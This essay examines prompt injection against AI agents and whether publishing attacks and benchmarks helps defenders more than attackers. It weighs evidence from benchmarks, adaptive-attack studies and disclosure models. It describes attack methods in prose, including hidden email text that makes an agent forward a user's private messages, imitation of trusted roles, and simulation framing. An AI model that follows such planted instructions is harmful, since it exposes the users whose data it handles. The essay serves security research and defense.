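# Public Prompt Injection Benchmarks and Published Attacks as Research Public Goods

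## Prompt injection and the idea of a research public good

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The attack is most dangerous against AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction writes something wrong, but an agent may forward private mail or delete files.

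University groups, government institutes and security firms study these attacks publicly, and the companies that sell agents also study them privately. People in the field disagree about how valuable the public research is and when publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders.

### How an agent comes to follow a stranger

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief, defines an agent as any system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires the system to perceive its surroundings, keep track of earlier turns and make plans, though an email assistant meets both definitions.

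When a user asks such an assistant to summarize the morning's emails, the software around the model assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model continues that text with a line that the software recognizes as a call to the mail tool. The software runs the call and adds the emails to the end of the same text. The model then processes the whole text again and continues it, perhaps with another tool call or the finished summary.

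Now suppose one of the emails comes from a stranger selling office chairs, and it asks whoever summarizes the mailbox to list it first and call it urgent. A human secretary would recognize the request as a sales tactic. The model receives the user's request and the seller's in a single run of text, and if it treats the seller's as the user's, it will put the chair email at the top of the summary. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agent designs generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input.

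Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a complete fix, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a small piece of text.

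Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's words, a tool's output and so on, and by training the model to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these tags determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put text written in the style of a user inside the tags for tool output. If the tags determined the role, the probes should have classified this text as tool output. In one model, they assigned 88% to "user" and 9% to "tool".

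The same probes predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. That is only a correlation, but when Ye and colleagues reworded one family of attacks to remove the imitated style and keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. They tested the attacks on OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones resist much better. The newer ones may keep track of who is speaking, or they may just have seen more attacks in training, and only the former would help against an attack nobody has tried yet.

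The safety report that Anthropic published with its Claude Fable 5.1 model in September 2026 describes a dangerous prompt injection, in which hidden text in an email requests the last month of internal messages and the agent forwards them. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email works on every inbox whose agent follows the hidden instructions. This kind of theft requires an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to let one agent do all three at once, but agents are useful because they can do these things. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it conceded that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

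### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The inbox example is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the assistant but places text in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, email or file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as when a customer gets an airline's chatbot to ignore the airline's instructions and reveal its confidential discount rules.

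A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by getting it to give instructions for a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, so Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote a post to distinguish them. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces this test. The boundary is still unsettled. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message impersonates something with more authority, such as the developer's instructions.

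In an indirect injection against an agent, the user is usually the victim and may never find out, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention "is impossible in the general case" while defenses in specific cases keep improving. A reader objected that the paper behind the first claim was about jailbreaks, and that a model built on something other than a single undifferentiated stream of text might do better. The objection is fair, since impossibility is well argued for present designs but has not been proven for every possible design.

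### Counting successes

Researchers measure resistance to prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Counting attempts and counting cases can give very different results. In one coding test, Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded when it ran without an extra layer of injection detectors. But at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the test's 40 scenarios (78%), with 200 attempts made at each.

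Even when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance of at least one success grows quickly with repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker who sends 50 emails, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the measurements do not support this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

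| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some cases are easier to attack than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time in half of all cases and never in the other half. The average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts now produce at least one success in about 44% of cases instead of 64%. The Fable 5.1 coding test shows this pattern. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would be about four in a billion, yet this happened in nine of the 40 scenarios. CAISI found something similar when it repeated attacks on five tasks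 25 times each. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

A test can also understate the risk, because a real attacker learns from failure. A static attack is a fixed set of injections written without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against that defense until it works or the budget runs out. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for one Claude model from 2024, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. Some tests, such as the coding test above, fall between the two. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it had adapted more to the scenarios than to the models being tested.

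It is unclear how far this applies to real attackers. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking, and that each repeated attempt raises their chance of being caught. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent one email assistant about 6,000 messages to get a secret out of it. Nobody succeeded, and Google suspended the account over the volume of mail. The challenge tested only one assistant guarding one secret, so it doesn't establish a general success rate, but it is a reason not to apply the formula mechanically.

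A success rate also depends on the set of attacks as much as on the model. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and the test setup had changed somewhat, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. On the September version, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from any other company.

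### Who pays for open work

Open research on prompt injection comes in three kinds. Benchmarks are shared sets of tasks and attacks that anyone can use to score an agent. CAISI used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. Demonstrations show an attack working against a product already in use. The third kind of research tries to break a published defense. Ye and colleagues did this to the role tags, using text that imitated a more trusted source. Their attack raised the success rate of data theft to between 56% and 70% on every model they tested. All but one of those models had resisted ordinary injections at least 98% of the time.

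Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A published benchmark fits this definition well. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding tasks, including the mass theft of a user's files, and then released the improved version for anyone to download. The original developers lost nothing. Work is only open to everyone once it is published, because a company that keeps its attacks in-house, or sells access to them, can exclude whomever it likes.

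Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a good benchmark costs 6 units to build and would be worth 2 to each of five vendors. Any vendor that built it alone would lose 4, so none does. If all five split the cost evenly, each would pay 1.2 and come out ahead. But each vendor does better still if it pays nothing and the other four pay 1.5 apiece, which still leaves them with a gain. If enough vendors wait for the others to pay, nobody builds the benchmark. The vendors' combined benefit of 10 also leaves out the benefit to customers, who bear much of the loss when someone hijacks an agent.

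The result depends on the numbers. A vendor that valued the benchmark at 7 would build it alone, even though its rivals could then use it for free, and the largest AI companies may be in that position. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems lack standardized benchmarks. This is consistent with undersupply, but it would also be expected in a young field.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so someone has to keep funding new ones. Anthropic reported in July that its models had saturated most public benchmarks, scoring so well that the tests no longer distinguished between models. It adopted a replacement developed jointly by Gray Swan, the UK and US government institutes and several AI developers. Much the same group worked together on the analysis of an earlier public contest in which, by CAISI's count, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts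 on 13 models. Vendors can therefore share the cost, at least when governments and a specialist firm take part.

Public prompt injection research differs from textbook public goods because attackers can use it too, and nobody can exclude them. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its September benchmark because they worked across many models. That makes them useful for testing, but it would also make them useful to attackers if anyone published them in full. In the toy example, building the benchmark leaves the vendors 4 units better off as a group. If its release also caused 3 units of damage through extra attacks, the net benefit would shrink to 1, and at 5 units of damage the world would be better off without it. This calculation should count only the damage that publication adds, since attackers may have already known the trick or been about to find it. Researchers can also reduce that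 damage by describing a method while withholding the payload, the exact text of the injection, though defenders then have less to test with.

Different guesses at these quantities lead to three views. The first is that researchers should publish attacks and benchmarks openly, because defenders gain more from them than attackers do, since attackers would find most of the tricks anyway. The second is that researchers should withhold or delay the most usable material, because attackers can copy a working injection faster than vendors can mitigate a weakness that has no complete fix. The third is that most of the work can be left to the vendors, who have the access, the money and a commercial reason to do it.

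## The case for publishing attacks and benchmarks openly

In October 2025, researchers including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr broke 12 published defenses for language models and described how they did it. They acknowledged in their ethics statement that attackers could misuse their automated attack. But they argued that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", because without capable public testing tools, people would keep building and deploying defenses that only look strong. They also wanted to expose the weaknesses before real attackers did.

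Nobody knows how strong a defense is until capable people have tried to break it. Its designers are poor judges of its strength, so outsiders have to test it, and they can check a claim about it only if they have the attacks and tests behind that claim. Without such checks, companies deploy weak defenses that they believe are strong. By this argument, withholding attacks does more harm than releasing them.

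### Kerckhoffs's principle

Parts of this argument are older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In the modern version, given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of key, and its designer should assume that everything else is public. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

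The practical reason is that an army can easily replace a leaked key, but if it depends on a secret design, a leak forces it to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They accept a secret in a defense only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A random code that an agent's software uses to mark off each email meets both conditions if the software draws a new code for every request. A fixed hidden instruction is a worse secret because someone may get the model to repeat it.

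The principle also applies to Anthropic's point that real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking. Their ignorance protects a product only until somebody leaks or guesses the design, so a designer shouldn't count on it.

But Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a designer should assume, and it doesn't imply that anyone should publish anything. Governments often keep the ciphers for their classified information secret, which is consistent with the principle if the ciphers would stay secure once exposed. Kerckhoffs made a separate argument for publishing attacks. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that he broke the ciphers of his day in print and insisted that he was not "acting like a bad citizen" by revealing weaknesses that foreign enemies might exploit. He thought officers would keep making blunders until they learned to decrypt messages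 themselves. Anyone who wants to justify publishing a prompt injection attack needs this second argument.

### Designers as judges of their own work

In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier writes that anyone can create a cipher they can't break themselves. It is hard to create one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis, and he thinks the only way to prove that a cipher is this strong is to have the best cryptographers analyze it for years. The mathematician Charles Babbage noticed in 1864 that people were overconfident in their own ciphers.

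Carlini and colleagues add that attacks often fail because of correctable mistakes in the attack, and a designer who wants the attack to fail has little reason to look for them. Random testing can also miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Researchers most often cite the history of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Very slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier misidentify it, even though a person sees no difference. The usual attack relies on the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the error, recalculates and repeats.

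*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had claimed that these defenses would hold against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine depended on spoiling the gradient calculation, in some cases by accident, which stopped the standard attack but left the underlying weakness in place. Athalye and colleagues got around this, for example by substituting a smooth approximation for the step that spoiled the calculation, and broke six of the defenses completely and one partly. The table gives four examples, where accuracy is the share of altered pictures that the classifier still got right.

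| Defense | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy against the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recode each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, and train on altered pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resize and pad the picture | 32.8% | 0% |
| Use a generative model to clean the picture | 46% | 9% |
| Transform the picture, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |

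The designers of the random resizing defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out a version of it by averaging the gradient over many random resizings. The recoding defense did worse than training the classifier on altered pictures alone, which gave an accuracy of about 50%.

Two of the nine defenses performed as their designers claimed. Both trained the classifier on altered pictures, and both sets of designers had run strong attacks on them. So designers can judge their work well if they attack it seriously. The October 2025 team told designers that they are often in the best position to find a defense's weaknesses. Designers tend to lack the will to look for them, but a company could in principle create it by paying its own staff to break its products.

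People can establish the strength of some defenses without attacking them. Athalye and colleagues left two defenses out of their evaluation because they came with mathematical proofs, although Carlini and colleagues caution that such proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples. An agent that can't send data out can't forward anyone's mail, however an attacker words the injection. The claim that only attacks reveal strength therefore holds mainly for defenses that rely on a model's learned behavior, as many defenses against prompt injection do.

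### What changed after the attacks came out

Almost no designers of new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Researchers also became more open with their code. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote, but Tramèr and colleagues could get code for every defense they studied, sometimes by asking for it. They credit community efforts and guidelines for the better testing. There is no comparison field in which attacks stayed private, but the timing fits the view that publishing them helped, and no other cause is obvious.

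Better testing habits didn't produce strong defenses, though. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they took from leading conferences, though nearly all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. They had fixed the list in advance, so they weren't reporting only their successes. They contacted the designers before publishing. For 12 of the defenses, the designers acknowledged that the attack worked, and for the other, nobody replied.

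Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reran an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to aim it at the new one. The researchers suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because these usually showed only the final, successful attack and left out how its inventors had found it. So they wrote up the whole process for each defense, beginning with their first guesses about where it might fail, and released all their code.

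This is good evidence for publishing methods but weaker evidence for publishing payloads, since the field already had plenty of finished attacks and designers were misusing them. Designers of agent defenses could misuse a library of working injections in the same way, by training a model to resist everything in the library and then taking its score as proof that the defense is strong.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concede in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, that even the simple version of the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. Publishing attacks openly did help researchers separate the approach that partly worked, training on altered pictures, from many that didn't work at all. This spared them wasted effort, though that is a smaller benefit than a solution.

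### What outsiders need in order to check a claim

Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defenses than attacking them. If every designer had released code, most of the rebuilding would have been unnecessary. Similarly, a vendor's reported attack success rate of 2% means little to an outsider who wants to check it but can't see which attacks the vendor tried or how many attempts it allowed.

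Published attacks on commercial language models are much more useful when vendors also let outsiders test a fixed version of the model. Rando and colleagues note that many vendors keep their models closed and update them without notice. If an outsider repeats a published attack and it fails, the vendor may have made the model more robust, or may only have blocked that wording. The outsider may not even know which version the original researchers tested.

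Outsiders such as conference reviewers, government institutes and rival vendors' security teams can also check a claim using material that the public never sees.

### How much harm false confidence does

There is less evidence that wrong beliefs about defenses lead to harmful deployments. The image defenses that Athalye and Tramèr broke were research prototypes. The language model defenses that the October 2025 team targeted included at least one commercial product, Google's detector Model Armor.

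But a weak defense does harm only if somebody relies on it. If a company would have connected its agent to customers' email anyway, adding a detector that stops only clumsy attacks leaves it slightly better off, and the October 2025 team considers detectors useful for that limited purpose. The harm arises when a company trusts a reported attack success rate near zero and so gives its agent a power it would otherwise have withheld, such as making payments. This probably happens, since companies buy security products to do things they would otherwise consider too risky. The ethics statement offers no estimate of how often it happens, or of the misuse on the other side of the comparison.

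### Sharing with evaluators and publishing to everyone

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The earlier steps, if true, show that capable outsiders should get the attacks, but not that everyone should. *WaveFake* (2021), a collection of faked audio for training detectors, illustrates how easily people move from the first conclusion to the second. In a note defending its release, it cites Kerckhoffs's principle and the view that withholding information from "the research community" does more harm, since attackers eventually adapt to any defense. But a public release reaches everyone who can download a file, a much larger group than the research community.

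Suppose that publishing an attack prevents 5 units of harm, because companies stop relying on a broken defense, and causes 2 units, because attackers copy it. The net benefit over staying silent is 3 units. Sharing the attack only with trusted evaluators and the affected vendors might prevent 4 units and cause half a unit through leaks, for a net benefit of 3.5, which would make it the best of the three options. If restricted sharing prevented only 3 units, full publication would be better. The argument for full publication therefore also depends on the premise that opening the attack to everyone helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who proposed a framework for such decisions, hold that this balance varies between fields.

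Supporters of openness have good reasons to believe the premise. Nobody can list in advance everyone who could find the next flaw, and whoever controls access may leave out critics. Small companies that build agents on other companies' models also need to know about attacks, but there are too many of these companies to warn confidentially.

There is also some evidence that attackers would find many of the tricks without help. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, which suggests that other skilled people could have broken the same defenses. However, they had to tailor each attack carefully to its defense. Publication adds little for attackers who can do that work themselves, but a finished payload greatly helps less skilled ones.

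The history of attacks on image classifiers is much better evidence of the benefits of publication than of its harms. An attack on a research prototype has no immediate victims, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that many real attackers had a financial motive to fool even a self-driving car. If a published injection works on a popular email agent, a thief can use it the same day. The October 2025 paper includes several successful injections, some of them cut short, and its ethics statement doesn't separately discuss whether readers needed the exact wording.

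Security researchers increasingly have to address such questions. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) acknowledges that research may enable malicious actors by disclosing tools and methods. The computing association USENIX requires every paper for its 2026 security conference to discuss ethics. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) also expects authors to share their code and data when they submit a paper, unless they explain why they are holding material back. One accepted reason is to keep attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". That reason expires for an ordinary software flaw when users install the fix, but prompt injection has no such fix, so it is unclear when the reason would expire.

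## The case for restraint in publishing attacks

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back its larger versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public. Critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding it was futile.

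In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying software security's disclosure norms to AI research. Disclosing a software bug often improves security, but only because of certain features of bugs that AI research may not share. They were writing about AI research in general, two years before the term "prompt injection" was coined.

### What decides whether publication helps

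Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research would prevent more misuse than it causes. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so an unfavorable answer doesn't settle whether to publish.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have the knowledge even if nobody had published it. Publication gives them little if they would have discovered the method themselves or heard of it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. Many people need help from a paper, even though a government's hackers may not.

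To use published research, attackers must also come across it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. A beginner may be able to use a paper that contains a complete working attack, but carrying out an attack from a bare idea can take money and expertise. Research on defenses can help attackers too, since they can practice against a published detector.

Publication most helps attackers who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Less able attackers can't use the research, and more able ones would have found the idea anyway. The limits of the zone depend on what researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, publishing it helps even very able attackers, while releasing ready-made attack code helps people who could never have written it.

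Defenders, too, may already know about a published attack or be unable to act on it. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well be the first to discover an attack on their own products. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to deploy. For example, a company can update its own website immediately, while replacing a vulnerable lock design requires work in every building that uses it.

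Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups find the same attack and each publishes because it expects the others to, the attack becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private. They say each group should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sensible advice for a field choosing its norms, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper on the same attack will appear tomorrow, since waiting would protect nobody. The rule also covers only publication by other researchers, so if criminals would discover the attack themselves, that still counts in favor of publishing.

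### Fields without a cheap fix

By these criteria, researchers often have good reason to publish ordinary software flaws. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe consider these points a reasonable argument for disclosure, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

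Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete countermeasure was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. A paper on how to make a new virus does less for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. The most extreme example is research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping anyone protect them.

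Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be hard to fix because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

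That reasoning doesn't directly apply to prompt injection, because the victim's agent is software that its vendor can change. Any shortage of fixes must come from how language models work.

### Why prompt injection is unlike a patchable bug

Suppose an attacker can take over a program by entering a name longer than 100 characters. The developer adds a line of code that rejects longer names. That line stops every long name, including those no attacker has tried, so publishing the attack afterwards endangers only people who haven't installed the fix.

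No developer has found an equivalent line for prompt injection. A vendor can block the exact text of an attack, but as David C points out, attackers have infinite ways to rephrase it. A vendor can also train the model on the attack, which makes similar attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas browser, yet *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which sets software security standards, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

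Even a complete fix can take years to spread. David C notes that SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked only around 2010, because few websites had adopted the protections.

Some weaknesses in agents are patchable, though. An agent's power to send mail to strangers comes from the ordinary software around the model, and developers can limit it. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's files. Researchers can report a missing limit like any other bug. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog essay, favors vulnerability disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture but not for individual prompts.

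A developer can limit what an agent can do without seeing any attack payloads. Payloads are more useful for training models to resist attacks and for testing detectors, but attackers can defeat both defenses by rewording the payload. This favors restraint, since the defenders who gain most from an attack's exact wording are using the less reliable defenses.

### Who would benefit from a published injection

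Anyone who can send an email can paste an injection into it, so publishing a finished payload helps even attackers with almost no skill. Whether it also helps skilled attackers depends on how hard the attack would be for them to discover themselves.

The public contest on 13 models gives some evidence for restraint. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found five families of attacks that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes in wording. The largest family, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the families each came from a single contestant, out of 464 competing for $40,000 in prizes. This suggests that most people wouldn't have found the best reusable attacks but could have copied them. However, the researchers grouped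 attacks by similar wording, which weakens this evidence because other contestants may have had the same ideas and phrased them differently. Attackers also don't need a paper to think of one of the most successful strategies, which was to offer the model rewards or threaten it with punishment.

A copied injection doesn't always work. Some of the contest's successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Contestants could also see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find these things out.

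AI models affect who can use published attacks and who needs them. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks on clients, argues that models trained on published techniques let unskilled people carry them out. Learning those techniques used to take time, which gave defenders a head start. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replies to calls for secrecy that a single request to a model can now produce an automated attack system, so researchers tell the better attackers nothing new. Both may be right. Publication does more harm if AI helps beginners apply published attacks, and less if it helps them discover their own. The net effect depends on how much attackers copy from researchers.

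Large vendors probably learn less from a published attack than small companies do. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that could see the Atlas agent's private reasoning, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. A startup that builds an agent on another company's model has no such access. More attacks don't always help defenders. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack.

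More publicity about the general danger adds little, since OWASP already ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language model applications should consider. But a company that knows about prompt injection may not know that a particular attack works on its agent, so specific findings remain valuable.

Vendors can sometimes deliver improvements quickly, as OpenAI did when it sent its retrained model to every Atlas user. Nobody can do the same for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Improvements also spread slowly if customers don't know they need them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the three companies paid researchers who found flaws in their agents but did not publicize the flaws.

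### A simple model of the timing

In this illustrative model, which uses invented numbers, N attackers already know an attack, and publishing it adds M more at once. The vendor fixes the flaw after T weeks if nobody publishes the attack and after t weeks if somebody does. Each attacker does the same harm every week until the fix, so total harm is proportional to attacker-weeks, the number of attackers times the number of weeks.

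Without publication, the harm is N·T. With publication, it is (N + M)·t. Publication therefore reduces harm if

N(T − t) > M·t.

The left side is the harm avoided because the fix comes sooner, and the right side is the harm the new attackers do before the fix.

Suppose 10 attackers already know about a flaw that would take 30 weeks to fix if it stayed unpublished, and 100 more would learn of it from publication. If publication gets the flaw fixed in 2 weeks, it avoids 280 attacker-weeks of harm from the first group and adds 200 from the second, so it helps. If the fix takes 20 weeks, publication avoids only 100 attacker-weeks and adds 2,000. Publication reduces total harm only if the fix arrives within about 2.7 weeks.

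The result changes if the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes only after the fix, because the new attackers then arrive too late.

| What the researcher does | When the fix comes | Harm in attacker-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Week 30 | 300 |
| Publishes immediately | Week 2 | 220 |
| Publishes immediately | Week 20 | 2,200 |
| Tells the vendor, publishes after the fix | Week 2 | 20 |
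| Tells the vendor, publishes after the fix | Week 20 | 200 |

Private reporting does less harm than publication, even when publication leads to a fix in two weeks, as long as the vendor fixes a privately reported flaw within 22 weeks. If the vendor takes longer, the original ten attackers can do more harm than 110 attackers could do in two weeks. A researcher who expects a vendor to ignore a private report therefore has a reason to set a deadline for publication.

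If no fix is possible, publication can't speed one up, and waiting for one would mean never publishing. The 100 new attackers add 5,200 attacker-weeks of harm in a year, assuming they would never have learned the attack otherwise. If they would all have discovered it after 10 weeks, publication adds only 1,000.

Prompt injection falls between these cases because defenders can make attacks less successful without stopping them entirely. Miessler argues that defenses are well worth having even if they reduce risk by only 50–90%. If publishing an attack leads to defenses that cut the harm each attacker does by 90%, the 110 attackers do as much harm as 11 did before, slightly more than the original 10. If publication had added 10 attackers instead of 100, any cut of more than half would have reduced the total harm.

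Withholding the payload would reduce the number of new attackers, perhaps with little effect on the defenses. Publication also warns users, some of whom will then stop giving an agent access to their mail, a benefit the model omits.

### What researchers withhold, and why

In November 2025, Disesdi Shoshana Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, made a sweeping case against publishing prompt injections. In the passages that Miessler quotes, Cox argues that disclosing successful prompts "does nothing to make anyone safer" because the attacks have no security fix. By Cox's account, a system hardened against 50,000 prompts would still face nearly endless variations, and an attacker can keep changing one published prompt until a version works.

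This goes too far, since a defense that stops half of all attacks still makes people safer, and developers need some attacks to build and test it. But Miessler accepts part of Cox's conclusion in practice. The professional testers Miessler knows may publish a technique or a category of attack but keep the prompts that worked against their customers private.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* shares Cox's premise that prompt injection can't be fixed but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that blocking one reported prompt and calling the problem solved only gives customers a false sense of security, and that researchers should treat injections like malware, which they share publicly as soon as possible. But as the essay acknowledges, they actually share the malware's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies an exact copy and doesn't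 let anyone rebuild the program. The hash of an injection would be just as safe to publish but nearly useless, because changing a single word produces a different hash.

The essay is more persuasive when it argues that customers need vivid demonstrations to make informed choices. Shevlane and Dafoe distrust the argument that users should decide for themselves, because users may end up with problems that have no good solution. But users of agents can take precautions. OpenAI, for example, advises them to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. Researchers can demonstrate the danger to these users without publishing a reusable payload.

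Several recent explanations for withholding attack text come from jailbreak research. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the strategies that worked, such as claiming an academic purpose, but omits the prompts because they could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit".

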